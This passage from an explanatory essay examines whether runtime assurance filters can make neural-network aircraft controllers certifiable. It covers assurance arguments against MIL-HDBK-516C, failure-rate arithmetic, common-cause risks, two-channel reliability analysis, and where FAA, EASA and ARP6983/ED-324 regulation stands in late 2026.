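The US military assesses airworthiness against its own criteria, listed in MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) describes how a manufacturer could satisfy some of them for an aircraft with a neural-network controller and a safety filter. Kerianne Hobbs, the lead author of the RTA tutorial, is a co-author.

They begin with the reasoning that the criteria take for granted:

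verified controller properties + verified vehicle properties → a safe aircraft

With RTA, it becomes:

simpler controller properties + verified RTA properties + simpler vehicle properties → a safe aircraft

The second version still includes the controller. The manufacturer has less to prove about it, but some requirements still apply. In the team's design, every function except the data recorder's was safety-critical, so adding a filter did not make the network non-critical.

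The researchers reviewed the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. They kept the handbook's own methods of showing compliance where those were practicable. For two criteria that a complex network could not easily satisfy in the usual way, they wrote an *assurance argument*, a structured explanation of why a set of evidence supports a claim.

Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events. The researchers say their argument partially satisfies this criterion because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. They list no limitation for Criterion 15.2.3, which requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the computer system.

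Two criteria may sound like a small contribution, but they were the ones that stood in the way of the network. The argument replaces the missing evidence with a long list of other evidence. To show that the filter's barrier functions are correct, a manufacturer would have to provide the following, among other things:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | Written specification, peer review and sign-off by the authority |
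| The vehicle model is good enough | Analysis, review and more detailed simulation, with checks that the simulation is valid |
| The disturbance limits are realistic | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, review by experts |
| The control rates and delays are known | Documentation |
| The barrier functions follow from the constraints | Mathematical derivation, with review by peers and experts |
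| The filter works in extreme and abnormal conditions | Analysis of those conditions, expert review and records of the vehicle's response |

Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence in total, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 proofs and other mathematical analyses. There are also 8 analyses of requirements, 8 analyses of simulation inputs, and 6 reviews. No category covers the network's training data or its accuracy.

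This is the most detailed support for the strong claim, because it shows how a manufacturer could move most of the certification work from the network to the system around it. Much of the list concerns the assumptions of the safety proof, such as the vehicle model and the disturbances. A manufacturer who changed the network could probably reuse most of the list.

However, the argument has not been tried in practice. The researchers had no time to analyse many important parts of the handbook, including the sections on systems and control behaviour, where the network's own performance may matter more. They also say that experts and regulators must always examine such arguments. Their work proposes a way to persuade an authority, but does not report that any authority has accepted it.

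### How often the network needs rescuing

Failure rates are another way to test the strong claim. In commercial aviation, the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours.

Suppose that a network needs rescuing 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and that an accident follows whenever the RTA system fails to rescue it. The accident rate is then:

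rescues needed per hour × probability that RTA fails in a rescue

If the learned component needs rescue at a rate of 10⁻³, the RTA system may fail in at most one of every million rescues to keep the overall rate of failed rescues at or below 10⁻⁹, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The rate of 10⁻³ depends on the conditions where the component flies. Without evidence for that rate in those conditions, nobody can tell whether one failure in a million rescues is good enough.

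The table shows how the requirement changes with the quality of the network. The last two columns give the testing needed to support each figure with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate or probability of p takes about 3/p failure-free hours or trials.

| Rescues needed per hour | Permitted RTA failures per rescue | Hours without a rescue | Rescues without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 30 | 300 million |
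| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 30,000 |

At one rescue per 1,000 hours, observing 3 million rescues in ordinary flight would take 3 billion hours. Showing directly that a network without RTA fails at most 10⁻⁹ times an hour would take just as long, so RTA does not reduce the amount of ordinary flying required. It helps because engineers can study the monitor and the backup by other means, such as mathematical proofs and tests that deliberately trigger a rescue.

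The figures are much easier to reach for less critical systems. ASTM developed its standard with uncrewed aircraft in mind. If an authority accepted one serious failure in a million hours for a small drone over open country, the RTA system could fail once in 1,000 rescues. About 3,000 staged rescues without a failure would support that figure, and a team could plausibly carry out many of them with real drones. The strong claim is therefore more credible for small drones than for airliners.

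#### Why the rate matters even with a proof

The safety proof makes the probability of a failed rescue zero only while its assumptions hold, and some of them will fail from time to time in any real aircraft. A supporter of the strong claim therefore cannot use the proof to argue that the number of rescues does not matter.

Suppose the computer running the monitor fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and the crew can detect a failure only by checking the computer before each two-hour flight. At a random moment in flight, the probability that the monitor is not working is about 10⁻⁵. If the monitor has to intervene once in 1,000 hours to prevent an accident, the accident rate from this cause alone is about 10⁻⁸ an hour, ten times the target of 10⁻⁹. With a network that required intervention only once in 10,000 hours, the same monitor would meet the target.

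Interventions, even successful ones, can also cause harm, as the false pitch-downs did on the Qantas flight. If each intervention has a one in 10 million chance of causing a fatal accident, 10⁻³ interventions an hour add only 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents an hour. One intervention every ten hours adds 10⁻⁸, even if the monitor never misses a danger. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may have to raise more false alarms, which makes the harm from each intervention matter more.

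The same calculation limits what a manufacturer can change after certification. Suppose a retrained network performs better on average but needs rescuing once in 10 hours instead of once in 1,000. If the RTA system fails once in a million rescues, the accident rate rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ an hour. The manufacturer could reuse the proofs about the RTA system, as ASTM hopes, because that system hasn't changed, but would need new evidence about how often the network needs rescuing.

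### Causes that affect the network and its backup together

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the RTA system is as reliable when the network fails as it was in testing. Brat and Pai ask designers to ensure this by preventing the conditions that make the monitored function fail from also disabling the monitor or the backup.

Suppose one rescue in 10,000 has a cause that also disables the backup, such as ice on a sensor that both controllers use. With 10⁻³ rescues an hour, the accident rate is at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Improving the rest of the RTA system will not reduce that minimum. Meeting the target would require such shared causes to account for fewer than one rescue in a million, which engineers would struggle to establish without knowing what makes the network fail.

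The multiplication can also go wrong when no single fault disables both parts, because some conditions are harder for both. Take an aircraft that spends 1 per cent of its time in fog:

| Conditions | Rescues needed per hour | RTA failures per rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fog | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |

The RTA system has to rescue the network about 10⁻³ times an hour, averaged over all flying hours. If engineers test the system by staging rescues at random moments of flight, it fails in about one test in a million. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 10⁻⁹ failed rescues an hour, which appears to meet the target.

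But almost all real rescues happen in fog, where the RTA system performs worst. The true accident rate is 0.01 × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour, about a hundred times higher than calculated. Both averages were accurate, but the RTA system was tested in conditions that did not match those in which it has to intervene for this network.

Engineers therefore need to know in what conditions the network fails, as well as how often. A retrained network might trigger the backup controller less often but in worse conditions, which could raise the accident rate.

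### A backup that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby avoided part of this problem in a 2012 paper on systems with two channels, one of which is "possibly perfect". In their analysis, channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that engineers can reasonably hope it contains no design errors. The system fails only if both channels fail.

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of A and B, because the same difficult conditions may defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, it handles every demand, so the system can fail only if A fails *and* B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary with the weather or the situation. For known values of the two probabilities, this gives:

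probability of system failure ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B is imperfect

This multiplication is still valid in the fog example. If the network is channel A and the RTA system is channel B, the accident rate is at most the number of rescues needed per hour multiplied by the probability that the RTA system is imperfect.

The result supports the idea behind RTA, because it justifies more confidence in a simple, thoroughly verified wrapper than the wrapper's test record alone would. But it does not remove the need for evidence about the network. If the wrapper has to intervene 10⁻³ times an hour, the formula meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if the probability that the wrapper is imperfect is at most one in a million. It is hard to imagine a review that could justify that much confidence in any software, let alone in a model of the physical world.

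If engineers could justify a probability of one in 1,000, the network could need rescuing no more than once in a million hours. Supporting that figure would take about 3 million hours without a rescue. This is a very demanding requirement, and the network was supposed to need no evidence at all.

The formula is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect RTA system fails every time. If engineers can also show that an imperfect RTA system would fail in at most one in 1,000 of the rescues this network needs, the accident rate is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ an hour. Three moderately strong claims then replace one extreme claim, but two of the three still depend on the network. One is about how often it needs rescuing, and the other is about how often an imperfect RTA system would fail in the situations where it does.

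Littlewood and Rushby also warn that an assessor has only beliefs about the true probabilities, and these may be wrong for the same reason. For example, a team that misunderstands how ice forms on a wing may overestimate both its network and its backup. "Perfect" means only free of design errors, so hardware failures need a separate calculation.

### Where regulators stand in late 2026

The American and European civil regulators have not finished their rules for learned components, and in the work they have published so far, they do not adopt the strong claim that runtime assurance makes such a component certifiable.

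#### The United States

In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, with principles and plans for introducing AI safely in aircraft. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency said the aviation industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a path to certification early in development. The agency also expected to be directly involved in such projects because they were new.

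*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a 2021–2024 research project for the agency, assesses RTA alongside other ways of reducing risk.

A more recent report from the FAA's technical centre, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), sets out a safety argument at the strictest assurance level for a system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with a runway. The argument is based on the Overarching Properties, a proposed set of general properties that an approved product should have. Developers could demonstrate these properties instead of following a fixed list of activities. This approach might leave room for RTA because it would let a manufacturer choose the evidence. But according to the FAA's notice at the front, the report is not agency policy.

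#### Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with formal rules. In a 2026 paper for an international meeting, EASA sorts AI systems into levels by the role people retain. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

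The first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it also leaves reinforcement learning for later, although many of the controllers in RTA research learn that way. EASA included reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems in the draft of its latest concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, but a concept paper is technical guidance, not regulation.

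EASA's approach relies on evidence about the learned component. Fenn and colleagues trace *learning assurance*, a process for showing that developers have trained a network properly, to the agency's first concept paper, which did not yet support highly critical applications. In its second AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product when existing rules do not fit it.

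#### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are jointly writing a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Regulators could accept compliance with it as a way of meeting their rules.

EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target for publication was June 2026 in slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented that month, but the end of 2026 on the working group's EUROCAE page. By early October 2026, there was no clear public sign that either body had published the final version. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, wrote in 2023 that the draft's guidance on system architecture was largely implicit. A manufacturer reading the draft at that stage would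 have found little about how much an RTA wrapper could reduce the evidence needed for a network.

#### Approvals that rely on runtime assurance

Authorities have already accepted systems that work like RTA. The US Air Force flies Auto GCAS, which monitors a trained pilot, and Brat and Pai also count the consistency checks that aircraft receivers perform on GPS signals. Neither the pilot nor the signals are a neural network, and both come with extensive evidence of their own, so these approvals do not show whether RTA can make up for a lack of such evidence.

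Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced an approval in which runtime assurance replaced evidence about a learned component. An unannounced approval could exist, because manufacturers and regulators keep much of a certification file confidential. A published special condition would be more informative than another general roadmap, especially if it specified the assurance level the network had to meet and how often the monitor was allowed to intervene.
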